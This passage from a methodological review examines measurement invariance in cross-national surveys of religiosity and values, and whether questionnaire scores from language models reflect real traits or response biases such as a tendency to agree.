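| Self-assessed religiosity | 41% | 53% |
| Prayer | 19% | 55% |

Prayer was the most invariant of the three, and a second index suggests that its deviations were small. But its intercept deviated in more than half of the countries, so averages remain hard to compare.

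Remizova and colleagues nevertheless conclude that researchers can compare the aligned country means with confidence. They simulated data from their estimates, and with 500 or more respondents per country the recovered means correlated at 0.99 or higher with the true ones. This seems to be weaker evidence than they suggest, because the simulation treats the aligned estimates as the truth and tests whether alignment recovers them. If the original estimates count a difference in intercepts as a difference in religiosity, the simulated data will contain the same error and the correlation will still be high. An older analysis by Meuleman and Billiet provides somewhat better support. They applied partial invariance to second-round data from 21 countries, and their country means correlated at 0.93 with the aligned ones, although both analyses used the same data.

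The best result for a religion scale comes from Toscanelli, Shino and colleagues (2022), in *Religiousness worldwide*. They tested the Duke University Religion Index, which has one item on attending services, one on private prayer, meditation or study, and three on how far faith shapes a person's life. Their respondents were university students in 26 countries and 1,912 adults in Namibia, whom they surveyed in three languages. The scale did not have the same structure everywhere:

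- In 13 countries, including the United States, Germany, Turkey and Malaysia, one trait was enough to explain the answers.
- In ten others, including India, Morocco, Ethiopia and Greece, and in Namibia, the answers fitted two traits better, religious activity and inner religiosity.
- China, Japan and Tanzania fitted neither model, because almost everyone scored low in the first two and high in the third, which left too little variation for estimating loadings.

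Within each of the first two sets, the scale reached scalar invariance by CFI, which never fell by more than 0.006 at a step. But when the researchers constrained the loadings to be equal, RMSEA rose by 0.015 in the first set and 0.039 in the second, exceeding the study's limit of 0.01. They had also sorted the countries by which model fitted them, which made invariance within each set more likely. On this evidence, one can compare American students with Turkish students but not with Moroccan ones, and Germans with Malaysians but not with Indians.

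Toscanelli and colleagues suggest a reason for the split. In less religious countries, religious people tend both to worship and to feel strongly about their religion. Where nearly everyone is religious, people differ more in how they practise. This explanation fits most of the countries but not Malaysia, and the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results.

Höllinger and Eder (2016), in *Functional equivalence and validity of religiousness indicators in cross-cultural comparative surveys*, compared three surveys: the World Values Survey, the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) and the Religion Monitor, a German foundation's survey of about 20 countries. They chose nine countries: Spain, Germany, Russia, the United States, Turkey, South Korea, Thailand, Taiwan and Japan. They fitted a model with two related traits to the ISSP data. One, which they call religiosity, covers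 belief in God, prayer and attendance. The other covers "eastern beliefs" in reincarnation, Nirvana and the powers of dead ancestors. The model fitted acceptably in Spain, Germany, Taiwan and Japan, was borderline in the United States and South Korea, and fitted badly in Turkey, where 95% of respondents believe in God, so answers to that item hardly vary.

The study fitted a separate model to each country, so it did not test whether the loadings were equal across countries. But the estimates look different. With the loading of attendance set to 1, the loading of belief in God was 1.19 in the United States, 1.68 in Taiwan and 0.43 in Turkey.

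### Why religious items change their meaning

Most of these studies show that an item behaves differently and suggest a reason, but few test that reason. Höllinger and Eder's comparison is useful here because the surveys used different wording for similar questions in the same populations. The figures are percentages of respondents.

| | ISSP | World Values Survey | Religion Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
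| Germany: believe in God | 54 | 65 | 65 |
| Thailand: believe in God | – | 33 | 82 |
| Turkey: attend at least monthly | 62 | 38 | 45 |
| Taiwan: attend at least monthly | 37 | 15 | – |
| Taiwan: pray several times a week | 22 | 39 | – |
| United States: no religion | 15 | 33 | 17 |

The World Values Survey asked people whether they believe in God, yes or no, whereas the Religion Monitor asked how strongly they believe and counted "somewhat" as belief. The two surveys found the same share of believers in Germany but different shares in Thailand. Most Thais are Buddhists, and perhaps a flat yes or no is hard to give in a tradition that does not centre on a creator. Remizova found statistical evidence that religious tradition matters. Measures of belief in God, prayer, self-assessed religiosity and confidence in religious institutions worked differently in populations with Abrahamic religions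 (Judaism, Christianity and Islam) than in others. This result does not show why they differed, and we can only guess how a Hindu who worships several gods reads the word "God" in a questionnaire.

Toscanelli and colleagues thought their item about experiencing the presence of the Divine might suit Buddhists poorly, but the scale measured consistently in Thailand, and in mostly Hindu India and Nepal. However, the respondents in these countries were students, and a scale can work well within one country without its scores being comparable to those from another.

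The attendance question has the clearest practical problem. In part of the Muslim world, men go to the mosque on Fridays and women pray at home. The Turkish ISSP therefore asked women whether they perform the Friday prayer, while the World Values Survey asked both sexes about the mosque. Höllinger and Eder attribute the gap between 62% and 38% to this difference in wording, which is plausible, although the surveys also used different samples in different years. In one round of the European data, attendance was so weakly related to the other two items in Turkey that Remizova and colleagues dropped that sample. Its standardised loading was 0.25, while most countries exceeded 0.60. They also suggest that the difference between men's and women's mosque attendance is the reason. Fitting the model separately to Turkish men and women would test this explanation, but they analysed each country as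 a whole.

People in East Asia have no weekly service to attend. They visit temples on holidays or on their own, and many worship at home. About nine in ten Thais in the Religion Monitor had a shrine at home. Survey teams therefore adapted the attendance question, asking about visits to a temple or shrine in Japan and about "religious activities" in Taiwan. The two Taiwanese surveys that used this phrase got 37% and 15%. An adapted question may suit each country better, but the item is then no longer the same across countries.

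Attendance is also hard to compare within Christianity. In the European data, its loading was similar in most historically Protestant countries but deviated in most Catholic and Orthodox ones. Remizova and colleagues report that *Dimensionality and Factorial Invariance of Religiosity Among Christians and the Religiously Unaffiliated* (Lemos, Gore and colleagues, 2019) also found attendance harder to compare among Christians than prayer or self-assessment. The sociologist Pascal Siegers has suggested that Protestants rely less on the church and more on personal experience to sustain their faith. This explanation came after the statistical result, and the European study did not test it.

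Prayer seems to work better across religions, but how often people pray may also depend on what their religion prescribes. Islam prescribes prayer at set times of day, whereas a Christian who prays in private may be asking for help or giving thanks. A Muslim of average devotion may therefore pray more often than a Christian of average devotion. Two findings fit this account. Meuleman and Billiet found a higher intercept for prayer in Turkey, meaning that Turks pray more often than equally religious people in the comparable countries. Remizova found the frequency of prayer unreliable for comparing Muslim countries with Christian Europe. Yet in the European data the loading of prayer was similar in most Catholic and Protestant countries and in the three Islamic ones. These results are compatible if prayer increases with religiosity by about the same amount in both traditions, but Muslims pray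 more often than equally religious Christians. Prayer would then be suitable for comparing associations but would mislead in comparisons of averages. The explanation based on prescribed prayer is conjecture, since none of these surveys asked people why they pray.

Surveys also differ in what they count as prayer. In Taiwan, the World Values Survey question covered how often people "pray or light incense", while the ISSP question covered only prayer. This may be why the World Values Survey figure is nearly twice the ISSP figure.

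The importance of religion is one of the more invariant items in the World Values Survey, but Babich and Murzikov (2025) doubt that it measures religiosity. They compared people who call themselves religious in four mainly Catholic societies, Spain, Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines, and found radically different answers about how important religion is in their lives. They conclude that the answers express an image of the religious person that depends on the social situation. This does not quite follow, because Filipinos who call themselves religious may be more devout than Spaniards who do. The comparison holds only the label "religious" constant, and that label is one of the items that shift between countries. The importance item may also partly measure national identity, if "important" sometimes means important to being a Pole or a Pakistani, but this is a conjecture.

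Babich and Murzikov also tested whether people say what their government would like to hear. They found that official support for religion and compulsory religious education go with a higher share of "very important" answers and a lower share of every other answer, even "rather important". They take this as a sign that people choose the safest option. But the shares add up to 100%, so when one rises, the others combined must fall. Countries with devout populations may also be more likely to require religious schooling. We would therefore expect this correlation whether respondents were intimidated or honest. Remizova has firmer evidence that politics affects a different item, "membership in religious organisations", because government restrictions on religion accounted for the differences in how that item functioned.

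Even the word "religious" fits some kinds of religion better than others. In Taiwan, describing oneself as religious correlates at 0.62 with the scale of belief in God, prayer and attendance, but at only 0.42 with the scale of eastern beliefs. Höllinger and Eder see this as support for Timothy Fitzgerald's argument that non-Western societies adopted a Western concept of religion that leaves out many of their own practices. A Taiwanese woman who honours her ancestors at a household altar may sincerely answer that she is not religious.

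### Values

The Inglehart–Welzel map has done no better than the religion scales. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested the map's two axes on all the survey's data from 1981 to 2014, along with two scales that Christian Welzel developed later, secular values and emancipative values. The later scales seemed closer to attitudes that people hold, but hardly more comparable. The study found comparability only among a small number of advanced post-industrial democracies. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, summarise the result as a lack of both configural and metric invariance elsewhere.

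The part of the study on emancipative values had a narrow base. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, points out that it covered four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them represented by a single country, and used a modified version of the scale. He repeated the test with all twelve items and all ten zones, which have names such as the Islamic East, the Reformed West and Latin America. The items form four components:

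- autonomy: whether children should learn independence and imagination, and not obedience;
- choice: how acceptable divorce, abortion and homosexuality are;
- equality: whether men should come first in education, jobs and politics;
- voice: whether free speech and more say for the people are priorities.

In every zone, at least one item had a loading that was below 0.30, statistically insignificant or negative. A negative loading means that people who score higher on the trait score lower on that item. The index as a whole therefore failed the configural test, and some of the structural differences were between the three zones that contain the most developed Western nations. In *Misconceptions of measurement equivalence*, Welzel and Inglehart (2016) argue that this kind of test is the wrong standard for an index of whole societies.

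Sokolov did find approximate scalar invariance for one component, "choice", across the ten zones and across the countries of the survey, using the Bayesian method that tolerates small differences between groups. He warns that the method is new and that researchers are still working out how to apply it. The surveys in Egypt and Kuwait did not include all three questions, so he could not estimate those countries' means. He suggests, but did not test, that "choice" may have passed because nearly all traditional societies had strict norms about sex and reproduction, which people everywhere can accept or reject, whereas political liberty and permissive parenting are more Western ideas.

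The Inglehart–Welzel map makes poor use of these comparable items, because it omits divorce and puts homosexuality and abortion on different axes. Its indices of post-materialism and of children's qualities resemble "voice" and "autonomy", which failed the invariance tests.

Surveys of Schwartz's values have a better record of invariance, though mostly in Europe. Wightman and colleagues, who used the European Social Survey to score ten language models, cite a 2008 study by Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz that found metric invariance for the survey's 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Metric invariance lets researchers compare how values relate to age or religious practice in different countries, but not how strongly people in each country hold them. Davidov's *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements* tested all three levels of invariance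 across 25 countries in the survey's second round, and Sokolov cites it as evidence of invariance problems in the short version. Schwartz later refined the questionnaire, and a 2017 study found the new version approximately invariant across European nations.

| Scale | Where researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity items, World Values Survey | sixth wave | approximate invariance in four overlapping groups of countries |
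| Religious Involvement, European Social Survey | 22 to 32 countries per round | metric and scalar rejected |
| Duke University Religion Index | 26 countries and Namibia | scalar within two separate sets of countries |
| Axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map | World Values Survey, 1981–2014 | comparable only among a few post-industrial democracies |
| Emancipative values | ten cultural zones | configural rejected |
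| "Choice" component | ten zones and the survey's countries | approximate scalar |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire, 21 items | Europe | metric |

### Closer to which group?

Without scalar invariance among the human groups, it is unclear what it means for a model to be closer to one group than to another. Suppose a language model answers a question about belief in God many times and says yes 75% of the time. In the table above, Germany's share is 65% in both the World Values Survey and the Religion Monitor, so the model is 10 points from the Germans. It is 42 points from the Thais in the World Values Survey but 7 points from them in the Religion Monitor. The model is therefore closer to the Germans in one survey and to the Thais in the other, and collecting more answers from it would not resolve the discrepancy.

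The same reasoning applies to positions on a map, where one can at least work out how large an error would be needed to change a conclusion. Let g be the model's distance from group B minus its distance from group A. If unequal intercepts may have displaced each group by up to d, the model is certain to be closer to A only when

g > 2d

The distances that Tao and colleagues measured from GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden and Jordan differ by 4.90 map units (g). To reverse the order, errors would have to displace both countries by at least 2.45 units in unfavourable directions. Errors that large seem unlikely, so the broad finding that this model answers more like Swedes than like Jordanians may well hold. But when two countries' distances from a model differ by only a few tenths of a unit, a displacement of 0.2 in each could reverse their order.

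This calculation also understates the map's problems, because it assumes that only the intercepts differ. Outside a few rich democracies, the axes lack even configural invariance, so the distance between Sweden and Jordan may not measure any common quantity. Comparing answers to the ten questions can still show that the model's answers resemble those of Swedes, but not that its values do.

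## Is strict invariance too much to ask?

Christian Welzel's index of emancipative values failed even the configural test across cultural zones, but Welzel thinks the test is at fault. *Misconceptions of measurement equivalence* argued in 2016 that a scale's links to other variables matter more than whether its items go together. *Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023; online 2021) extended the argument. Two teams of methodologists replied in the same journal, and Welzel answered them. If Welzel is right, the failed tests are a poor reason to abandon the Inglehart–Welzel map, and perhaps also to exclude language models from it.

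### Answers crowded at the end of a scale

In a very religious country, most answers to a question about God on a ten-point scale lie at or near the maximum of 10. They therefore vary little and correlate weakly with other answers, even if people there understand the question exactly as people elsewhere do. Welzel and colleagues argue that this is a main source of non-invariance when group averages are far apart. The limits of a scale restrict variation this way in every culture, so in their view a failed test does not show that cultures understand the items differently.

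In an invented example, three groups answer two religiosity items on a scale from 1 to 10. The same rule produces the answer to each item in every group:

answer = 5 + 2 × trait + error

The error is −1 or +1 with equal probability, independently for each item. Each group is split equally among less religious, average and more religious people, with adjacent levels one unit of the trait apart. Anyone whose answer would exceed 10 answers 10.

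| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trait | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Mean answer if the scale had no end | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Mean answer given | 5 | 9.17 | 9.83 |
| Correlation between the two items | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Average change in the answer per unit of trait | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

All three groups understand the items alike, since each has an intercept of 5 and a loading of 2. Yet a straight line fitted to the answers is eight times as steep in A as in C. Multi-group factor analysis will detect this difference if the scale also has items whose answers stay clear of the upper end. If all the items flatten equally, the flattening will appear as a smaller spread of religiosity in C, and the estimated loadings will be equal. The argument therefore applies to scales whose items lie at different distances from the upper end, as many do. Such flattening may explain the low loading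 of belief in God in Turkey.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that Welzel overlooks factor models for ordered answers. These models treat each answer as covering a range of an underlying inclination, and they estimate the thresholds at which people move from one answer to the next. Inclinations of 11 and 15 both produce a 10, and the model estimates the correlation between the inclinations rather than between the recorded answers. With enough respondents, this can recover much of the information lost at the top of the scale. But the model assumes that inclinations follow a particular distribution, usually a bell curve, and the result depends heavily on that assumption when nearly everyone chooses the same answer.

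Methodologists do not always use these models themselves. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, describes a study by Seddig, Maskileyson and Davidov of three items on age discrimination, to which most respondents gave the lowest answer. The researchers treated the answers as ordered categories in the main test but as continuous in the simulation that led them to trust the country means. Davidov also co-wrote the reply to Welzel. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), the other team of critics, agree in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* that multi-group factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions.

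Welzel seems right that a failed test does not show why it failed. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) makes a similar criticism of the standard test. But this does not make comparisons of averages valid. In the example, B and C would be 2 points apart on a scale with no endpoints but are 0.67 points apart on the real one. A researcher who measures distances between groups will still get them wrong, even though nobody has misunderstood anything.

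In their rejoinder *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) offer a mathematical proof that differing averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. They direct it at multi-group factor analysis "especially in its mainstream version", so it seems largely not to apply to models for ordered answers. Proving that closed scales can make a test fail also does not show that they did so in a given case. A ceiling would not easily explain the negative loadings Sokolov found, because it would weaken a positive relation between trait and answer but not normally reverse it.

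### Reflective and formative measurement

In reflective measurement, the trait causes the answers. The factor model is reflective: if religiosity makes people both pray more and attach more importance to God, the two answers should rise and fall together. In formative measurement, the answers make up the score:

score = w₁ × answer 1 + w₂ × answer 2 + w₃ × answer 3

The weights w determine how much each answer counts. Bratt uses alcohol consumption as an example. Adding up someone's beer, wine and spirits gives a sensible total even if wine drinkers rarely drink beer, so weak correlations between the items don't invalidate the total. Welzel and colleagues regard value indices as formative, which would make a test of equal loadings irrelevant.

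Maksim Rudnev, who worked with Remizova on the studies of religiosity, disagrees. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), he asks how valuing children's independence could make up for a lack of tolerance of homosexuality. A score of 0.5 on the index might mean tolerance, independence or a moderate amount of both. Tolerance and independence have no obvious common unit, unlike alcoholic drinks, which can be added up by their alcohol content.

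Rudnev (2016) published Welzel's answer in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*. Welzel argues that outcomes provide the common measure. If two countries reach the same total through different answers, and the totals have the same consequences, he considers the different mixtures of answers interchangeable, which he calls compositional substitutability. Rudnev had also called formative logic authoritarian, because the researcher decides that a concept exists and then blames the population wherever the items do not correlate. Welzel replied that by this reasoning medicine could not define health. That is a fair defence of defining an index in advance, but it does not show that the index describes something the respondents themselves value.

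Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's team give too little theoretical argument for treating values as formative and do not discuss the drawbacks for validating a scale. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures in Cross-National Surveys*, describes some of these drawbacks. Researchers who use a simple sum assume that the answers contain no error, that every item contributes equally, and that people in every nation use the answer scale with the same units and reference points. The last assumption is much of what a test of scalar invariance checks, so researchers who adopt the formative view still rely on it without testing it.

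Sokolov also gives an example of how one could justify a formative index. In the sixth wave of the World Values Survey, respondents rated how essential various things are to democracy, including religious authorities interpreting the laws and the army taking over when the government is incompetent. Welzel and a colleague had combined such answers into a measure of authoritarian notions of democracy, which did not reach configural invariance across 60 countries. But there is little reason to expect people who confuse democracy with theocracy to also confuse it with military rule, and someone who makes both mistakes misunderstands democracy more than someone who makes one. The two items also have different correlates. Average religiosity accounts for 53.4% of the variation between countries on the religious item, and a measure of state repression accounts for 63.5% on the military one.

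The Inglehart–Welzel map is harder to defend in this way because its weights come from a principal component analysis, which relies on correlations between items. Rudnev raises a similar objection to Welzel, who had earlier defended emancipative values by citing similar component loadings in ten cultural zones. If correlations between items don't matter, they can't be evidence for the index.

### Outside variables as evidence

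Instead of testing invariance, Welzel proposes checking whether a score relates to other variables as theory predicts. Psychologists call these expected relations a nomological network. At the country level, emancipative values show strong relations of this kind, even though the items that measure them are only weakly related to each other. Welzel's explanation is that much of an individual's answer is random error, which cancels out in a national average.

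Sokolov's slides show where that explanation stops working:

observed country average = true average + country error

Averaging over more people does not remove the country error, which might come from a bad translation or a national habit of agreeing. If the country errors are unrelated to the true averages and to the outside variable, they weaken the observed link:

estimated slope = true slope × V / (V + U)

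If the variance of the country errors is a quarter of the variance of the true country averages, the estimated slope is 80% of the true one. This supports Welzel's argument, because strong country-level links are more likely to be understated than exaggerated, but the order of the countries can still be wrong.

Country errors that are related to the outside variable can inflate the link instead. Suppose people in poorer countries agree more readily with whatever an interviewer reads out, and agreement counts as traditional. The index will then correlate with national wealth even if values do not. For this reason, Meuleman and colleagues argue that outside links presuppose comparable scores and cannot replace a test of comparability. They give two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distorted the conclusions. Fischer and colleagues make the same point with earlier research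 on intelligence and response styles, two simulations, and the "choice" index from the World Values Survey. The "choice" example complicates both sides' arguments, because that component had done best in Sokolov's invariance tests.

According to the 2023 rejoinder, non-invariance in emancipative values does not harm their explanatory and predictive power. Even if that is true, predictive power across many countries is weak evidence that a comparison between any two of them is accurate. If an index correlates at 0.98 with the true country averages, the typical country still deviates from its predicted position by √(1 − 0.98²) = 0.20 standard deviations, and a few may deviate by much more.

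Bratt notes that Meuleman and colleagues do not address the difference between individual scores and national averages, and used the European Social Survey to test whether it matters. The survey measured trust in other people and trust in political institutions with three items each, and the data come from 546,954 respondents in 39 countries between 2002 and 2024. Scalar invariance failed across countries, but simple national averages still correlated at 0.983 or higher with scores from the alignment method, which allows for differences in loadings and intercepts. Averages over time within one country were less dependable. The correlation for political trust in Belgium was only 0.786.

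These results support Welzel for trust in Europe, though both sets of scores come from the same answers and would share any bias that affects all items. Bratt's data contain a likely case. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the survey's tenth round replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust fell in those countries, and it was higher both before and after. Bratt had predicted the fall, since people are freer to give unflattering answers when no interviewer is present. An invariance test across 23 countries did not detect the problem:

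| Share of parameters that differed between countries | Round 9 | Round 10 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in other people | 7.6% | 6.9% | 11.4% |
| Political trust | 27.1% | 18.3% | 23.0% |

The countries were most comparable by this measure in the round when they used different methods. Leitgöb and colleagues write that invariance "simply guarantees" that measures can be compared, but Bratt's result is good evidence against that. Bratt still recommends the test as one check among several, which seems the most defensible position.

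*The Mismeasure of Culture* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) argues that invariance testing grew out of concern for fairness when institutions select individuals, and that its assumptions are usually irrelevant to comparing societies. A commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that invariance should not decide which comparisons researchers may make, but doubts that correlations with outside indices are sufficient proof of comparability.

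### What each standard would require of a language model

Under the strict standard, a language model's answers would need the same loadings and intercepts as people's. But a model that answers ten questions once is a single respondent, and a loading can't be estimated from one respondent. Researchers could use many models, many runs of one model or many personas, but a loading estimated from one of these kinds of sample might not hold for the others. Most of the newer models in The Economist's comparison lay beyond the Western democracies on the map, so some of their answers are probably near the ends of the closed scales. If such models fail an invariance test, part of the cause could be the arithmetic that Welzel describes. If every model gives the same answer on every run, even a factor model for ordered answers can't estimate loadings, because the answers don't vary.

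Comparing one model with one person asks for more than scalar invariance. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that two people with the same total score can have different expected traits if they come from different groups. When the score is equally reliable in both groups, the gap is:

difference in expected trait = difference in group means × (1 − reliability)

If the groups are one unit apart and the reliability is 0.8, the gap is 0.2 units. The gap arises because an unusually high score in a group with a low average is more likely to contain a lucky error. To apply the correction to a language model, a researcher would have to decide which population the model belongs to.

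The formula is also relevant to Welzel's proposal to count measures as equivalent "whenever they produce the same outcomes". If outcomes depend on the trait, people with equal scores but different expected trait levels will on average have different outcomes, even on a perfectly invariant scale. Sočan cites a 1995 theorem by Millsap that measurement invariance and equal prediction of outcomes can both hold only under restricted conditions. A scale can therefore meet Welzel's lenient standard without meeting the strict one, or the reverse. The conflict matters less for national averages, where random error is small.

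Any ten answers from a language model can be added up into a formative score, but the lenient standard accepts that score only if it predicts something outside the questionnaire. National wealth and state repression are not properties of a model, so the outside variables would have to be mostly things the model does in other settings. Researchers would have to name them before looking at the results. A model with a high secular score might be expected to suggest prayer or a visit to a priest less often when a user describes a bereavement. One with a high self-expression score might more often side with a teenager who wants a different career from the one their family has chosen. The mix of languages and sources in the training text could also serve as an outside variable, though developers rarely disclose it.

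Welzel's criterion would allow models and people to be put on one scale only if the relation between survey scores and advice were also the same in both. To test this, people who had answered the survey would need to write advice on the same bereavement, so that researchers could check whether a person and a model with equal scores give similar advice. Repeating the questions to the model would not be enough, because a constant habit, such as preferring high numbers, would remain in the average, as a country-level error does. Sokolov recommends checking that a national index relates more strongly to its expected correlates than to signs of careless or automatic answering, such as the share of contradictory answers. The same check would be useful for models.

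Small samples are another obstacle. If a value score correlates at 0.5 with some behaviour across twenty models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77, even if we treat models from the same company as independent.

Didenko and colleagues cite this dispute in explaining the method of GYROval, their benchmark for comparing the values of models. They list Welzel, Fischer and Kusano among those who find strict invariance too restrictive, and Meuleman on the other side, although Fischer, in a 2023 commentary, agrees with Welzel only in part. They also note that the human index fails the invariance test. This is a reason to expect less of the human data, but it does not make a model's score easier to compare with those data. The benchmark does not meet the lenient standard either, since Didenko and colleagues collected no outside criterion and no human answers. They therefore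 limit their claims to whether the ranking of models is stable, and they cite other studies in which models' value scores correlated only weakly with what the models did.

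## Do questionnaire scores describe a trait of the model?

A language model that fills in a questionnaire once is a single respondent, and loadings can't be estimated from one respondent. As Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) write in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, "no instrument can be validated on a single individual".

A Slovak who answers a survey belongs to an obvious population, and researchers can interview a thousand more people from it, but it is much less clear what population GPT-4 belongs to. Sühr and colleagues ask whether it is one individual whose answers vary a little or a population from which each prompt draws a new member, and they find no agreement among researchers. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) treated each of 17 models as an individual. They left out factor analysis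 and Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of how closely the items of a scale agree, because both require a proper sample and it is unclear what a proper sample of models would be.

### Four substitutes for a population

The closest equivalent to a human sample is a set of different models that each answer once. If models that give higher ratings for the importance of God also give higher answers for frequency of prayer, the covariance reflects differences between models, much as a human covariance reflects differences between people. But models are less independent of one another than randomly chosen people are. Several may come from one company, and most were trained on much the same text, so fifty models may be equivalent to far fewer than fifty independent respondents.

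Researchers can also give one model the same questions many times, with random sampling of its answers. The meaning of a covariance between items then depends on how they present the items. If each item goes into a new conversation, the answers to different items are independent, so the expected covariance is zero whatever the model is like. If the whole questionnaire goes into one conversation, each answer can depend on the earlier ones, and the covariance reflects how much one answer constrains the next. Peereboom and colleagues used the second method, requesting 401 completed questionnaires from each of three GPT models at randomly chosen temperatures.

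Changing the prompt around the question is another way to get variation. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put World Values Survey items into 625 contexts, the combinations of four situational features with five settings each, and mapped the answers onto Schwartz's ten values. Two items covary if a change of context moves the answers to both. This may happen because the context brought out a value, or because its wording made the model choose higher numbers.

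When a model is given personas, the variation in its answers comes from the people it is told to imitate. Sühr and colleagues used a hundred short descriptions, including one of a vegan who works in marketing and practises yoga. If descriptions that mention a church choir raise a model's scores on questions about both God and prayer, those scores covary because the model associates choirs with both. A model with no religiosity of its own could produce the same covariance.

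These kinds of covariance need not agree. In data that pool several models and several personas,

total covariance = covariance of the models' averages + average covariance within models

and the two terms on the right can have opposite signs. Take the invented items "I am religious" and "Religion plays no part in my life". Within each model, devout personas may accept the first statement and reject the second, which gives a negative covariance. But if some models prefer high numbers and others prefer low ones, the models that agree more with the first statement will also agree more with the second, and the covariance between models will be positive.

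### Early attempts to recover human traits

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the Big Five Inventory-2, a 60-item personality questionnaire that measures extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. In human samples, the items separate fairly cleanly into these five traits. Without personas, most of the models' answers hardly varied, even at higher temperatures, so factor analysis was impossible. With personas, the items did not separate into the five traits for any of the models. The table gives averages over the five scales, with all items in one conversation.

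| | Cronbach's alpha | CFI with one trait per scale | CFI with three narrower traits per scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The columns after the first show that the assumed traits do not account for the models' answers. The human data do not fit well with one trait per scale either, but they come close to the usual standard with three. Alpha alone, in the first column, would suggest that the questionnaire worked at least as well in Llama 2 and GPT-4 as in people, since 0.7 or higher is conventionally acceptable. Sühr and colleagues could not run multi-group confirmatory factor analysis because no model's answers fitted on their own.

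Peereboom and colleagues got similar results with repeated samples. They compared the GPT models with 365 people on the HEXACO-60, which measures six personality traits, and on a scale of dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, so they had to leave it out of the factor analysis. On the dark traits, the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had too little in common for factor analysis. On the HEXACO-60, the confirmatory analysis gave impossible estimates for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4, and an exploratory analysis found mostly arbitrary groupings. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items.

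Average scores would have hidden all this. In people, honesty and humility correlated negatively with the dark traits (−0.33 to −0.57). The correlations in GPT-4 were also negative but weaker, which a researcher could have taken as a sign of construct validity. In GPT-3.5 they were around +0.41, so higher scores on honesty and humility tended to accompany higher scores on dark traits such as sadism.

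A factor made of reverse-keyed items is expected if a model chooses numbers partly without regard to the statement. Sühr and colleagues found direct evidence of this on another questionnaire, where the models tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. After recoding, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items should give the same score, but on a five-point scale the forward-keyed scores were higher by 0.6 points in GPT-4 and 1.5 in the other two models. The average gap among about a million people was close to zero. GPT-4's gap was larger than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

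### Response bias in 56 models

All of these models are now several generations old. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models, 46 open-weight and ten proprietary. Each model counted as one respondent and answered each item in a new conversation at temperature zero. The main instrument was a 300-item Big Five inventory that 20,993 people had also completed. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. For neuroticism, for example, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed.

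Their measurement model adds a response bias to the trait:

answer = midpoint + k × (trait − midpoint) + bias + error

Here k is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The bias is positive if the respondent leans toward high numbers and negative if the respondent leans toward low ones. It moves all the answers in the same direction, whereas the trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions. Averaging over many items removes most of the error:

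forward mean = trait + bias

reverse mean = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

and solving the two equations gives

trait = midpoint + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − midpoint

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3. Its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8) / 2 = 3.2, which is nearly neutral, and its bias toward high numbers is (4.2 + 3.8) / 2 − 3 = 1.0 point. Using only the forward-keyed items would give a high trait score of 4.2, while using only the reverse-keyed items, recoded so that a high score means more of the trait, would give 6 − 3.8 = 2.2.

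Across respondents, and with trait and bias unrelated, the covariance of the two means is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. Its sign therefore shows which of them differs more from one respondent to the next. The two means correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82 in people, depending on the trait, and at between +0.61 and +0.81 across models. The models that agreed more with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with items like "I keep my cool". If r is this correlation, then

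share of variation due to bias = (1 + r) / 2

For neuroticism, r is +0.68 across models and −0.82 across people, so the share is 84% for models and 9% for people. Across the five traits, the share ranges from 81% to 90% for models and from 9% to 16% for people. Five models answered every item with the same number, but the correlations across models were still between +0.55 and +0.74 without them.

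The 84% is the share of the variation between models that comes from bias, not the share of any one model's score. It would also be high if every model had the same strong trait and only a modest bias. That does not seem to be the case here. Most models gave similar answers to items with opposite meanings, so their estimated traits cluster near the midpoint of the scale for all five traits.

The same measurement model explains why alpha can be so misleading. After recoding, two items with the same keying have a covariance of

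variance of trait + variance of bias

while two items with opposite keying have a covariance of

variance of trait − variance of bias

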